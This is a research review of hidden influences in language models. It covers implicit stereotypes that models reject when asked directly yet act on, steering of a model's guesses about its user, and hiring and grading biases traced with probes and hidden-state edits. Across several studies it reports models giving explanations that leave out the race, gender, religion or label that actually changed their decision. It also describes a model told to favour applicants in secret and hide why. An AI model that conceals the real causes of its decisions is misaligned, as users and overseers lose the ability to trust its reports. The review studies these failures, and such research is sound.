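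There is some evidence that a model would give a similar answer if asked. In an example from Gilg and colleagues, steering Gemma along the preference vector, which also controlled its choices, moved its rating of its own willingness from 0 to 12 on a scale meant to run from 1 to 10.

Other researchers have compared stated preferences with choices more systematically. Gilg and colleagues took their method of calculating utilities from *Utility Engineering*, a 2025 study by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues. According to Berg and Kaiser, Mazeika and colleagues asked models about hypothetical outcomes and found that larger models' preferences fit a single ranking better. Berg and Kaiser also describe a 2026 follow-up in which Ren and colleagues compared what models reported feeling with several kinds of choice, including whether to end a conversation, and found that these measures agreed more in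 more capable models. They report that Tagliabue and Dung (2025) found that the topics models said they preferred often predicted their choices in a virtual environment, even when those choices had a drawback.

However, Berg and Kaiser also cite Mikaelson and colleagues (2025), who found that models' preferences about outcomes specific to AI were often incoherent. Gilg and colleagues cite Khan and colleagues (2025), who warn that the format of the questions strongly affects what researchers measure. A model's stated preference may therefore differ from its choice because the two questions were worded differently. To show that unstated information was responsible, a researcher would need to test whether a probe predicts the choices better than the statements do on tasks where the two disagree.

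The closest example of a denial comes from another of Berg and Kaiser's experiments. They steered OLMo-2-32B while it worked and gave it a tool that removed the steering, without telling it what the steering did. It used the tool on about 35% of turns under the strongest negative steering, 4% to 5% under positive steering and about 7% under steering in random directions. In one turn, the model both used the tool and wrote that, as an AI, it had no personal experiences. But the steering was active while it wrote, so the model may have reacted to the gloomy tone of its earlier replies, which it could read.

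## Stereotypes that a model rejects and then acts on

Refusal training teaches a model to decline certain requests, but the model can still use the information it withholds in many other tasks, most of which look harmless. A model that has learned to decline questions about the average IQ of roofers may have learned nothing about how to advise a roofer who wants to go back to school. Training it to refuse the roofer's question too would not solve this, because people want an answer to it. Rewarding good advice would help only if the people rating the answers could tell when a stereotype had influenced one, which is difficult because a single recommendation of an easy course looks reasonable.

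Shrivastava and Holtzman illustrate this risk with a hypothetical model that steers someone in a "low IQ" occupation toward a "low IQ" course of study. They did not test this example, and they call for future work on indirect tasks that need no jailbreak. Research on social stereotypes has come closest to doing that work.

### Word associations and decisions

*Measuring Implicit Bias in Explicitly Unbiased Large Language Models* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2024) starts by noting that GPT-4 passed the usual tests of bias. For example, when a question about two people did not give enough information for an answer, GPT-4 pointed this out 98% of the time. PNAS published the journal version as *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (2025).

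The researchers adapted the Implicit Association Test, in which psychologists measure how quickly people pair a social group with pleasant or unpleasant words. Their version for language models does not use reaction times. The prompt lists some words and asks the model to write one of two names or groups after each. The score is

bias = (share of A's words that fit the stereotype of A) + (share of B's words that fit the stereotype of B) − 1

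In one example, GPT-4 divided fourteen school subjects between "girl" and "boy". Five of the seven subjects it assigned to "girl" were humanities and five of the seven it assigned to "boy" were sciences, so the score is 5/7 + 5/7 − 1, or 0.43. An even split scores 0 and a completely stereotyped one scores 1. GPT-4 scored 1 when it divided sixteen pleasant and unpleasant words between "white" and "black".

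In the decision test, the model writes short profiles of two people and then assigns them to two roles. For example, it decides which member of a married couple, Julia or Ben, should lead a workshop on weddings and which should lead one on management. GPT-4 tended to give Ben the management workshop. It also tended to recommend candidates with Black, Asian, Arabic or Hispanic names for lower-status jobs.

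Across eight models, including GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, both tests found bias for 19 of the 21 stereotypes, but the decisions were less biased than the associations. The models refused about 20% of the decision prompts and none of the word-association prompts, a gap one would expect if refusal depends on what a request looks like.

To see whether associations predict decisions, Bai and colleagues had GPT-4 do the word task and the decision task in a single prompt. Each additional point of association bias multiplied the odds of a discriminatory decision by 2.68 (95% confidence interval 2.1 to 3.4). If a model with a score of 0 made such decisions half the time, a model with a score of 1 would make them 73% of the time. However, GPT-4 had already written its associations when it made the decision, so it may have just stayed consistent with its own text. The biased decisions it made without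 the word task in the prompt are better evidence of unstated influence, although they cannot show how closely its associations and decisions are linked.

The study also compared prompted associations with associations measured from embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent the meaning of a text. The two measures correlated at 0.36 across prompts and at 0.72 after averaging the prompts for each stereotype. The prompted associations predicted decisions better than the embeddings did. These results are weak evidence about GPT-4's hidden states, because the researchers had no access to them and used embeddings from separate OpenAI models. In Llama 3 8B, an open model, the two measures agreed only after averaging, and the prompted associations again predicted decisions better.

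### Choosing between two people

GPT-4 made fewer biased decisions when it judged one person at a time. It agreed that a female student should study science in 91% of cases and the humanities in 100%. The stereotype was much more visible when GPT-4 had to assign one student to science and another to the humanities.

Logit margins help to explain this. Suppose GPT-4's margin in favour of "yes" is 3.0 when the question is whether Ben should lead the management workshop and 2.6 when it is about Julia. The probabilities of "yes" are then 95% and 93%, so the model will usually approve either of them. If it has to choose between them, the part of the margin they share cancels, leaving a difference of 0.4 in Ben's favour. The model then picks Ben 60% of the time if it samples its answers, and every time if it always gives the more likely answer.

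Asking a model to choose between two people is therefore a sensitive test for small preferences, but it doesn't measure well how much they matter. Separate judgements of each person are more relevant for an assistant that only advises one user at a time. GPT-4 showed bias in these too, approving unfavourable roles more readily for members of marginalised groups, with a yes-to-no ratio of 0.85 compared with 0.59 for other people.

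### Decisions by simulated people

*Actions Speak Louder Than Words* (Li, Shirado and Das, 2025) compared what models answer about social groups with how they act when playing members of those groups. In the explicit test, the model read about a situation and a person's decision, such as leaving home before a possible flood, and was asked which group the person most likely belonged to. It could answer "unknown". In the simulation, the model wrote 100 personas for each group and then made the decision as each persona.

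Three sets of groups (gender, race or ethnicity, and political ideology) and four situations made twelve cases. For each case, the researchers subtracted the lowest group's rate of choosing an option from the highest group's rate:

| Model | Explicit test: significant cases | Explicit test: average gap | Simulation: significant cases | Simulation: average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 12 of 12 | 0.81 | 2 of 12 | 0.07 |
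| GPT-3.5-turbo | 9 of 12 | 0.74 | 10 of 12 | 0.55 |
| GPT-4-turbo | 0 of 12 | 0.00 | 9 of 12 | 0.51 |
| GPT-4o | 1 of 12 | 0.08 | 11 of 12 | 0.55 |

Some of GPT-4o's gaps between groups were at or near the maximum. When the authorities advised against joining a protest, 99 of 100 Asian personas stayed away, while every Black and Native American persona joined.

The two tests in the table differ in more than directness, which complicates the apparent finding that newer models hide a bias they increasingly act on. The simulation offered no option like "unknown". Its instructions for writing a persona also asked how likely the person would be to act in the situation, for example to evacuate, so the model wrote the stereotype down before acting on it. Without this step, GPT-4o's decisions about the flood showed no significant difference by gender or race. GPT-3's low scores in the simulation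 are not evidence of fairness, because it made much the same decision for every persona. Part of the increase in newer models' scores therefore reflects their ability to play a character.

People who use a model to simulate a population may also want it to show group differences. Li and colleagues found six differences that several studies of real people supported, and GPT-4o's decisions went in the same direction in all six. But the gaps between its personas were often extreme and would mislead anyone who used such a simulation to plan an evacuation.

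### When a model does not recognise the subject

If safeguards respond to the subject of a request, they should fail most often when the request involves a group without naming it. Hofmann and colleagues tested such a case in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect* (Nature, 2024) by comparing models' responses to African American English and Standard American English. Dialect features alone led models to give harsher sentences in hypothetical criminal cases and to assign speakers to less prestigious jobs, as Yan, Wu and Le (2026) report in *Locating and Controlling Implicit Personalization in Large Language Models*.

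In *Aligned but Blind*, Sun, Mao and colleagues (2025) asked the 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 whether it agreed with stereotypes linking "black" to negative traits, guilt or weapons. In a separate test, they had the model pair the words itself. Post-training reduced agreement with the stereotypes from 49.6% to 8.1%, while stereotyped pairings rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, where 50% would mean no bias.

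The bias disappeared when the prompt replaced "black" and "white" with names associated with Black and white people, such as DeShawn and Jake. The rate of stereotyped pairings was 38.5%, somewhat below an even split. When the prompt made clear that the words were colours, the rate was 93.6%, about the same as when the prompt didn't explain them. The post-trained model therefore seemed to read "black" and "white" as colours.

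The researchers checked this on the smaller Llama 3 8B by copying the hidden states for "black" and "white" into a second prompt about whether a masked word referred to race or colour. In the post-trained model, these states favoured "color" almost exactly as much as states from a prompt about colours did, while states from the names favoured "race". In the base model, neither answer gained much.

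They then replaced the hidden states for the two words during the pairing task with states from the phrase "Race: black and white". Stereotyped pairings fell from 97.3% to 71.2%, a little over half of the way to 50%. The replacement worked best in early layers.

Sun and colleagues conclude that the model's safeguards stay inactive because it does not detect race. But the model may be treating "black" and "white" as colours rather than as descriptions of people, and following the many English phrases in which black is gloomy and white is pure. In that case, some of the largest effects in Bai and colleagues' study, which used the same two words, are weak evidence of racial bias, though their models also showed some bias against names of African and Arab origin. On either interpretation, the intervention supports the argument about gaps in safety training, because the model gave a less stereotyped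 response to the same request once its hidden states represented the request as being about race.

### Tests of newer models

All of these results come from models that developers have since replaced. In *Could you be wrong*, Hills (2025) gave ChatGPT-4o one of Bai and colleagues' word lists in July 2025. The model paired all seven words about home and family with Sara and all seven about work with John, which gives the maximum score of 1. Hills ran the test more than ten times with similar results, and reports comparable results for Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1.

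This demonstration uses only one stereotype, so it cannot show whether the bias grew or shrank between generations, but it makes it unlikely that developers had removed such associations by mid-2025. Kayser-Bril's rankings of European cities by intelligence suggest that open models still had them in 2026. None of these tests covers the strongest models of late 2026. The evidence on advice, which matters more to users than word lists, is newer and more mixed.

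### Changing a model's guess about its user

A model usually needs some guess about who is asking before a stereotype can affect its advice. In *Designing a Dashboard for Transparency and Control of Conversational AI*, Chen, Wu and colleagues (2024) looked for such guesses in Llama 2 Chat 13B. They had language models write thousands of conversations while playing users of a given age, gender, education or socioeconomic status, then trained linear probes to recover these attributes from Llama's hidden states. The best probes were right on 94% to 98% of the conversations held back from training.

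To test whether the model's guess affects its answers, they wrote 30 questions for each attribute, such as how to style one's hair for a formal event. They had the model answer each question twice, pushing its hidden states toward opposite values of the attribute, such as a college education and only some schooling. GPT-4 then tried to match each answer to its value. It was right on all 30 questions for age and for education, 29 for socioeconomic status and 28 for gender, compared with about 15 expected by chance.

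The best directions for steering differed from the best directions for detection. The most accurate probes used the hidden state after the words "I think the age of this user is", or the same sentence with another attribute. The probes that Chen and colleagues trained at the end of the user's own message were slightly less accurate, but steering along their directions worked better. Sadeghi and Becker later found the same difference between steering and detection for truthfulness and sentiment.

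When asked about transport to Hawaii, the model first suggested both direct and connecting flights. After the researchers set its guess about the user's socioeconomic status to low, it falsely claimed that there were no direct flights. A user would have had no reason to suspect that this claim depended on such a guess.

These results show that a guess about the user can change the answer, but not how much it does so in ordinary use, because the researchers chose questions whose answers might depend on the attribute and pushed the guess hard toward opposite extremes. Education is the attribute closest to the IQ of roofers, but the study did not specifically test occupations or advice on what to study.

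### Hints in place of a stated identity

Neplenbroek, Bisazza and Fernández (2025), in *Reading Between the Prompts*, asked models directly about the user's identity, which the dashboard study did not do. They built conversations from templates in which a user mentions foods, drinks, hobbies or character traits that stereotypes link to a group, but never names the group. They then asked three open models questions such as "What is my race?". The models named the stereotyped group in at most 2% of their answers.

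After conversations with stereotypically Asian content, however, a probe of the hidden states classified the user as Asian 98.8% of the time in Gemma 2 9B, compared with 7.4% after neutral conversations. In Llama 3.1 8B, the figure rose from zero to 24.6%. Some indirect answers changed too. When the user asked for a story about attending a festival from "my culture", Llama wrote about Korean street food and K-pop.

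The probe results call for some caution because the researchers took the readout after inserting the sentence "I think the race of this user is". Completing that sentence requires a guess, so the model may have formed one only at that point. The model wrote the festival story without that sentence, but a request for a story about the user's culture also encourages a guess.

Steering gave mixed results. When users had stated their identity and then mentioned things associated with another group, pushing the hidden states toward the stated identity made the models mention it more often. When users had not stated their identity, pushing toward "no information" should have removed the stereotype from the indirect answers, but the models generally mentioned the stereotyped group even more often. The probe's direction for "no information" may have worked well for detection but poorly for steering,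 or the answers may have depended directly on the foods and hobbies rather than on a guess about the user.

Yan and colleagues compared conversations that differed only in whether the user's messages contained cues such as a Kwanzaa celebration or a piece of slang. Each conversation ended with a request for five films. In all five models they tested, which had 7 to 14 billion parameters, cues associated with Black users and with children changed the recommendations, but cues associated with white users did not.

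The more a cue changed the hidden state at the end of the request, the more it tended to change the films, with a correlation of up to 0.87. This correlation is less informative than it sounds, because the researchers measured the hidden state in layers they had picked for their effect on the output. A larger change in those layers should produce a larger change in the answer, whatever the change represents.

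The intervention is better evidence. For each type of cue, they averaged the changes over conversations to get a direction v and altered the hidden states with

h′ = h − α(h·v)v

With α = 1, this is ordinary ablation, which removes the component along v. The researchers tried values up to α = 5, which reverses the component and makes it four times as large. The share of films that fitted the stereotype fell significantly in 7 of 18 combinations of model and cues. In the clearest case, the share of gender-stereotyped films from Mistral 7B fell by 0.169, or almost one film in a list of five, while the share of race-stereotyped films barely changed. For each combination, the researchers reported whichever strength worked best, so 7 of 18 is a generous count.

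An instruction to ignore demographics generally had less effect than the intervention, and it sometimes moved Mistral's recommendations in the wrong direction. A model can therefore be influenced by a cue even when the user asks it not to be. However, someone who mentions Kwanzaa may get films about Black families because of the topic rather than because the model inferred the user's race, and Yan and colleagues acknowledge that their design can't separate these explanations.

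### Real conversations

The largest test with real users found much smaller differences between groups. In *Topics as Proxies for Sociodemographics*, Neplenbroek, Sarti and colleagues (2026) used more than 34,000 conversations between people and chatbots, and what the users had reported about themselves. They added questions on salary, benefits, medical care, law and politics to the end of each conversation and recorded how three open models, including Qwen3.6 27B, answered.

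When a model recommended significantly different salaries for different groups, the gap between the two most distant groups averaged $342 and never exceeded $883. On the yes-or-no questions, the most distant groups got different answers to at most two questions out of 50. Differences between individual conversations were far larger, with recommended salaries varying by up to $20,000. The topic of the earlier conversation, such as travel or a job search, best predicted the answers.

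The models were also bad at guessing who their users were. Of the seven attributes that Kimi K2.6, a larger model, guessed, it did better than always naming the most common group only for gender and English proficiency. Probes on the hidden states of Gemma 3 12B and Llama 3.1 8B did better than chance but still poorly.

These findings are a good reason to doubt that the effects in artificial conversations are common in practice. In Yan and colleagues' main experiment, every message from the user contained a cue, which is true of few real conversations. The 2026 study also has limits. The models saw only one earlier conversation before each question, while an assistant that remembers months of conversations would have more information about the user. The study also recorded only final answers, which is appropriate for measuring harm to users but misses any influence that shifts probabilities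 too little to turn a yes into a no.

Unlike these users, a roofer who asks for career advice will usually state his occupation, so the model does not have to guess it. It only has to associate the occupation with intelligence, and Shrivastava and Holtzman found such associations. The weak guesses about age and ethnicity in real conversations therefore offer little reassurance about the roofer's case.

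### Expression, influence and wanted adaptation

A prompted association is arguably not hidden, because a model that writes "Sara" after "wedding" has expressed the stereotype in plain text. The prompt gives it two names, fourteen words and no facts about either person, so a stereotype is nearly the only basis for sorting the words. When Hills asked ChatGPT "Could you be wrong?", it replied that it had followed traditional gender roles and that the user had not specified any other criterion. This later explanation may not describe what caused the answer, but it shows that the model could easily state the stereotype it had used.

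The objection is largely right about word-list tests, which show that a model has learned a stereotype and will use it when it has little other information. Bai and colleagues doubt that a model with no such associations would be desirable, since it might be unable to recognise stereotypes in other people's writing. The objection is weaker for tests of decisions, because someone who asks who should run a workshop has not asked for a stereotype. However, GPT-4 wrote the two profiles in that test, and it may have given Ben the management experience that justified choosing him. Checking the profiles for such differences would show whether the influence was unstated.

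Another objection is that people want some adaptation. A child who asks for films should get ones suitable for children, and Yan and colleagues warn that removing the influence of age could remove this protection. An answer that becomes less true or less useful because of a guess is harder to defend, as with the flights to Hawaii. Neplenbroek and colleagues report that Poole-Dayan and colleagues (2024) found that models gave fewer factual answers when a short biography described the user as less educated, less proficient in English or from outside the United States.

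Users also can't object to an adaptation they don't know about, and asking the model is unlikely to help. The 2025 study of stereotyped hints cites work by Kantharuban and colleagues, who found that models did not disclose such adaptation when asked. Chen and colleagues instead displayed the model's guesses beside the chat and let users correct them. The 19 people who tried this, mostly students or researchers, generally welcomed it.

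### What a clean test would need

A clean test of leakage needs a direct question that the model refuses to answer, an indirect task that it answers normally, and an intervention on the withheld information that changes its answer to the indirect task. Sun and colleagues come close to all three, but their intervention changed whether the model represented race, not the stereotype about it, and pairing words is hardly an indirect task. Neplenbroek and colleagues used more natural tasks, but a model that does not name the user's race may be withholding a guess or may not have one, and their attempt to remove the guess failed.

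The career-advice example could meet all three conditions with existing models and data. Gemma-2-9b-it refused to estimate the average IQ for 80% of occupations, but it would presumably answer a roofer who asks what to study. Raters who don't know the user's occupation could score how demanding the recommended courses are.

The researcher would have to keep the roofer's message the same and change only the model's estimate of the roofer's IQ, by pushing the hidden states at the word "roofer" toward higher or lower IQ. Comparing the advice given to roofers and lawyers would not isolate the effect of that estimate, because occupation is a legitimate reason for different advice. A roofer may want to build on practical skills, and a lawyer already has a degree. As controls, the researcher would push the hidden states along the directions for income and years of schooling, disturbing them by the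 same amount. If only the IQ direction changed the difficulty of the recommended courses, and the model's stated reasons never mentioned ability, this would show that an estimate the model refuses to give can still influence its advice. Ablating the IQ direction would then test whether the model ordinarily relies on that estimate.

Such an experiment would not need many answers. If the difficulty scores had a standard deviation of 2 on a ten-point scale, about 250 answers per condition would give an 80% chance of detecting a half-point shift.

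## Hiring and grading decisions with unmentioned causes

An employer who screens applicants with a language model gives it a résumé and asks whether to interview the person. The résumé usually includes a name, which often suggests gender and race, so the model receives this information even if the employer doesn't want it to. Hiring is much easier to test than career advice to a roofer because an experimenter can change only the name.

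### Matched résumés

Earlier studies had found that a simple instruction not to discriminate removed race and gender gaps from models' hiring decisions. Karvonen and Marks (2025), in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, tested whether this still holds when the prompt looks more like one from a real employer. They copied 111 real résumés from people in information technology, changing only the name, email address and pronouns to suggest a Black or White man or woman. They measured bias as the difference in interview rates between these groups.

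Every prompt contained one of four anti-bias instructions. The shortest reminded the model that discrimination is illegal. Another threatened legal consequences and prohibited both favouring historically disadvantaged groups and discriminating against them. The other two told the model to look for hidden assumptions and to judge only evidence relevant to the job. Unless stated otherwise, the gaps below are averages over all four instructions.

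In a simple prompt, these instructions kept the gaps in four open models to no more than about 2 percentage points. Karvonen and Marks then added a company's name, the job's location and a description of the company's culture from its careers page. With Meta's details, the racial gap for Mistral Small 24B grew from 2 to 11 points. Three commercial models current in mid-2025 (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) had racial gaps of 6 to 9 points. The largest gap in any setting was 12 points, though single instructions produced gaps of up to 15. Wherever a gap appeared, it favoured Black over White candidates and women over men.

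Part of the increase may come from how many candidates the models accepted. Mistral accepted 87% of candidates in the simple setting but only 40% in the realistic one. If most résumés are well above the threshold, a small preference changes few decisions. A preference that causes an 11-point gap at an acceptance rate of 40% would cause a gap of about 5 points at 87%. The simple test therefore probably hid some of the bias, although that doesn't account for the whole increase.

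Having the commercial models write a sentence or two of reasoning before deciding removed the racial gap when the prompt added only Meta's details. The gap returned when the prompt also said that only about the top 10% of candidates should get an interview.

The mentions of diversity on Meta's careers page do not seem to explain why the gaps favoured Black and female candidates. The gaps were about as large after Karvonen and Marks deleted those passages, and a description of the software company Palantir produced gaps in the same direction.

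The wording of a job posting can still have a large effect in other models. Kitahara and Yamaguchi (2026), in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs*, had six small open models rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. When the posting stressed equal opportunity, Black candidates averaged 8.45 and White candidates with the same qualifications averaged 7.16. When it called for a "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style, Black candidates averaged 6.25 and White candidates 6.16. An audit that used only one of these postings could find a large racial gap or almost none, depending on which one it used.

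### What the written reasoning leaves out

Karvonen and Marks checked the commercial models' reasoning only in settings with a statistically significant gap. They searched it for words about race and gender, and had GPT-4o read it as well. Neither check found a case in which a model gave race or gender as a reason.

They looked more closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, which can write longer reasoning. In one setting, it chose to interview Black and female candidates 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the name and pronouns on 63 résumés, and its reasoning did not mention race or gender for any of them.

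In one example, a model assessed the same résumé under two names, Tamika Williams and Todd Baker. Both times, it praised about 20 years of experience, a degree in electrical engineering and a military background, and criticised the layout. It decided to interview Williams on the grounds that her skills would transfer from government work to a technology company. It rejected Baker on the grounds that his experience was mostly in government and he had not worked at a modern technology company. Either explanation sounds reasonable alone, and a recruiter would normally see only one.

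The evidence that race or gender influenced the decisions comes from comparing how many changed in each direction. A single changed decision doesn't prove it, since a new name can tip a borderline case for unrelated reasons. Suppose the decision changes on 24 of 111 résumés, 18 times in favour of the Black candidate and 6 times in favour of the White one. The gap is (18 − 6)/111, or 10.8 points, and if race made no difference, a split at least this uneven would occur about 2% of the time. But the 6 changes in the other direction suggest that some of the 18 also had unrelated causes. The written reasoning could therefore be complete for some of the 63 résumés, but not for all of them.

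Explanations of a sentence or two may have been too short to include minor influences, but Claude 4 Sonnet wrote long lists of strengths and concerns and still left these factors out. The anti-bias instructions may also have contributed to the omissions, because a model told to disregard race is probably less likely to mention it.

### Moving hidden states to a midpoint

Changing the name shows that something about the name affects the decision. Karvonen and Marks tested whether the model's internal representation of race and gender is responsible by leaving the résumés unchanged and editing the model's hidden states, using a method called affine concept editing.

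They first averaged a model's hidden states over texts about one group, and then over matching texts about the other. The texts were short invented scenarios from an earlier study of discrimination, not the résumés. Call the two averages r₊ and r₋. They subtracted one from the other and divided each number in the result by its standard deviation, so that numbers that vary a lot anyway count for less. Scaling the result to length one gives a direction u. The midpoint between the two groups along this direction is

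b = ½(r₊·u + r₋·u)

and the edit replaces every hidden state h with

h′ = h − (h·u − b)u

After the edit, every hidden state has the value b along u. The researchers applied the edit along a race direction and a gender direction at once, at every token and in every layer.

For example, suppose that hidden states consist of two numbers with standard deviations of 1 and 2, and that the group averages are (3.5, 10) for White and (0.5, 2) for Black. The difference is (3, 8), which becomes (3, 4) after dividing by the standard deviations. Its length is 5, so u = (0.6, 0.8). Along u, the group averages have the values 10.1 and 1.9, and the midpoint is b = 6. The edit then treats two copies of one résumé as follows:

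| Name on the résumé | Hidden state | Value along u | Change | Edited hidden state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White-sounding | (4, 7) | 8 | −2u | (2.8, 5.4) |
| Black-sounding | (3, 4) | 5 | +1u | (3.6, 4.8) |

Both edited states have the value 6 along u. Ordinary ablation would set that value to zero, moving the first state by 8 instead of 2. In early trials, such moves left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers, so Karvonen and Marks chose the midpoint.

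The edited states in the example still differ, and so do the edited group averages, at (1.04, 6.72) and (2.96, 5.28). Dividing by the standard deviations gave u a different direction from the difference between the averages, so moving states along u cannot make the averages equal. A newly trained probe could still tell the groups apart, as in Jiang's experiments, so the edit does not erase race or gender from the model.

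### Effects of the edit

The edit reduced race and gender gaps to less than 2.5 points in every setting and usually to less than 1 point. It also worked when the résumés had no names. Karvonen and Marks instead indicated race with a line about membership in a college's alumni network, using the historically Black colleges Howard and Morehouse for Black candidates and Georgetown and Emory for white ones. The models favoured graduates of Howard and Morehouse, and the edit removed this preference. The colleges differ in other ways, such as prestige, but an edit based on a race direction found in unrelated texts should not remove a preference based on those differences, so the models had probably inferred race from the college.

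The prompts stayed the same and only the hidden states changed, so the edit must have caused the change in the gap. This is stronger evidence than a correlation between a probe's readout and a model's choices. The edit could have shrunk the gaps by disrupting the models generally, for instance by making them accept or reject nearly everyone, but Mistral's acceptance rate fell only from 40% to 33%, which by itself would shrink an 11-point gap to about 10. Applying the same edit along random directions would be a stricter control.

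The cost in general ability was small for most models. MMLU is a multiple-choice test of knowledge in many subjects:

| Model | MMLU score | Interview rate, simple setting | Interview rate, realistic setting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Small 24B | 79.9% → 79.8% | 86.9% → 85.5% | 39.7% → 32.9% |
| Gemma-2 27B | 75.7% → 75.2% | 95.2% → 94.9% | 79.6% → 79.3% |
| Gemma-3 27B | 77.3% → 76.2% | 92.8% → 94.6% | 83.1% → 86.7% |
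| Gemma-3 12B | 73.2% → 69.5% | 85.6% → 84.9% | 53.5% → 67.0% |

Karvonen and Marks attribute the changes in the last column mainly to the correction of bias, but this can't be the whole explanation for Gemma-3 12B. Closing a 12-point racial gap by raising White candidates to the rate for Black candidates would have increased the average by 6 points. Closing an equally large gender gap by raising men to the rate for women would have added another 6. The actual increase was 13.5 points, so the edit also made this model more lenient for some other reason.

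An average can hide further side effects, since all the résumés came from one field. In *Measuring Mechanistic Independence*, Shan and Mueller (2025) tested a related intervention on 41 professions. They had Gemma-2-9B match each profession with a race, a gender or a level of education, then switched off features that had contributed most to its answers. The features came from a sparse autoencoder, as in the study of truth probes by Tiwari and colleagues.

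Switching off the features that the model used to match names to races reduced racial stereotyping of professions by 34% overall, and the model's accuracy at matching names dropped by only 2%. The answers for engineers, developers and sheriffs became much more evenly spread across races, but those for janitors, sewers and carpenters became more skewed. An employer who tested the intervention only on software developers would have missed the increased skew in other professions.

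With education, the same approach made the model assign a bachelor's degree to nearly every profession, and its answers moved 76% further from the actual distribution of degrees in the United States. Switching off features chosen by their correlation with education levels brought the answers 31% closer to that distribution. Shan and Mueller had the model pair words and switched off features, while Karvonen and Marks moved hidden states to a midpoint. Shan and Mueller's results therefore do not directly show what Karvonen and Marks's edit would do outside information technology, but they are a good reason to check that edit separately for each occupation.

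### A representation without a hiring gap

A model can represent people differently by race or gender without a measurable difference in its decisions. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?*, Fuentes and Mueller (2026) looked for a direction that represents a person's expertise. They subtracted a model's average hidden state for beginners' statements from its average for experts' statements, such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years."

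Steering along this direction changed hiring decisions on a version of the same 111 résumés. Steering toward low expertise reduced the share of candidates accepted from 78% to 53% for Gemma-2-9B and from 95% to 41% for Llama-3-8B. The models' expertise readouts also differed between demographic groups, but hiring rates did not differ significantly.

The demographic shifts in expertise may have been much smaller than the pushes used for steering, or some other influence may have cancelled them out. With so few résumés, the test could also have missed a gap of a few points. It is also doubtful what the direction represents, because candidates Llama rejected often had higher expertise readouts than those it accepted. Fuentes and Mueller argue that such hidden differences could still surface under other conditions. This remains a prediction, though a plausible one given how easily company details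 brought out gaps in Karvonen and Marks's study.

### An automated search for unmentioned factors

Testing for race and gender requires someone to suspect them first. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated the search for other factors. They grouped the applications for a task by similarity and showed 30 of them to a language model, which proposed factors that might affect a decision. The model did not see any decisions, so it could not tailor its guesses to them. It then wrote instructions for adding each factor to an application and for removing it. Another model discarded factors whose edits changed too much else in the application, which eliminated about two thirds of the proposed factors for the hiring task.

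The remaining factors went through a test much like the one for matched résumés. The model under study judged both versions of an application and wrote its reasoning each time. A factor counted as an unmentioned influence if significantly more decisions changed in one direction than in the other and the model cited it as a reason in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Dismissing a factor as irrelevant also counted as citing it. The significance test became stricter as the number of proposed factors grew, because with dozens of factors some would otherwise pass by chance.

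To check the method, the researchers gave Gemma 3 27B secret instructions to favour certain loan applicants and hide the reason. The search found 34 of 40 such biases. When they instead instructed the model to state its bias openly, the search correctly excluded all 40.

They then used the method to test seven models, including GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4 and Grok 4.1 Fast, on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In hiring, the effects of unmentioned factors were about 3 to 5 points. All the gender effects they report across the three tasks favoured women, and all the race and ethnicity effects favoured minorities. The search also found factors that nobody had specified in advance. QwQ-32B preferred candidates who spoke Spanish for a job that did not require it, and both Gemma models preferred loan applications written in a formal tone.

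Religion also influenced Claude Sonnet 4, which approved loans 3.7 percentage points more often when the application mentioned a minority religion instead of a majority one. It cited religion in only 12% of the cases where its decision changed. In one pair of applications with the same finances, it treated the applicant's debt as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other.

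Arcuschin and colleagues used strict tests that discard weak results, so the number of biases they report is a lower bound. They describe their effects as lower bounds for the same reason, but the reported sizes are not, because estimates inflated by chance are more likely to pass a strict test. About a third of the reported effects also have 95% confidence intervals that include zero, so the consistent direction of the effects is more convincing than any single figure.

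Whether a model mentions a factor depends on the task. English proficiency had an unmentioned effect of 2 to 5 points on loan decisions in three models. In a hiring test, English proficiency changed the interview rate by 21.5 points, but the model cited it in 79% of its responses. Searches for unmentioned factors are designed to exclude influences that a model states, even when they are large.

Models also differ in how often they mention such factors. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one factor related to race in 67.5% of its ordinary responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok's reasoning sometimes presented an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes as irrelevant, though a factor described as irrelevant may still influence the decision. The search excluded many factors for Grok because it mentioned them, so its short list of unmentioned biases is not evidence that it treats applicants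 more equally.

### Graders and irrelevant labels

Developers also use language models to grade other models' answers, and they can use the grades in training or published rankings. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts and asked them to choose the better one and briefly explain why. Half of the pairs were answers to factual questions and half were short stories. The researchers added an invented label after each text, such as "Response 1 was written recently (in 2025)."

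Each model judged every pair twice, with the labels swapped the second time. If it chose the first text in 60% of pairs when that text had the label "2025", and in 30% when it had the label "1950", the shift is 30 points. Swapping the labels cancels any difference in quality between the texts, as well as any preference for the one that comes first. For stories, three of the models gave these results:

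| Label that a positive shift favours | GPT-4o | Claude 3 Haiku | Llama 3 70B | Highest rate of mentioning the label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Written in 2025, not 1950 | 16 | 71 | 14 | 0% |
| Written by a human, not a language model | 16 | 25 | 11 | 0% |
| Educated author, not uneducated | 8 | 65 | 46 | 5.5% |
| Older author, not younger | 8 | 29 | 15 | 0% |
| Male author, not female | −2 | −6 | −2 | 0% |
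| Black author, not White | 0 | 4 | 8 | 0% |

The date and source, and the author's education and age, all influenced the grades, but the models rarely or never mentioned this in their explanations. Gender and ethnicity had no systematic effect in any of the six models. In the hiring studies, however, a name or pronoun was enough to change decisions. A model may therefore use a person's gender in one kind of judgement and ignore it in another.

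The explanations also mentioned information that had little or no effect on the models' choices. On factual questions, Qwen3-235B mentioned the author's ethnicity in 46% of its explanations, although the label shifted its choices by only 3 points. Gemma 3 27B mentioned it in 25%, with a shift of 0 points. Whether an explanation mentions a factor is therefore not a reliable sign of whether that factor influenced the grade.

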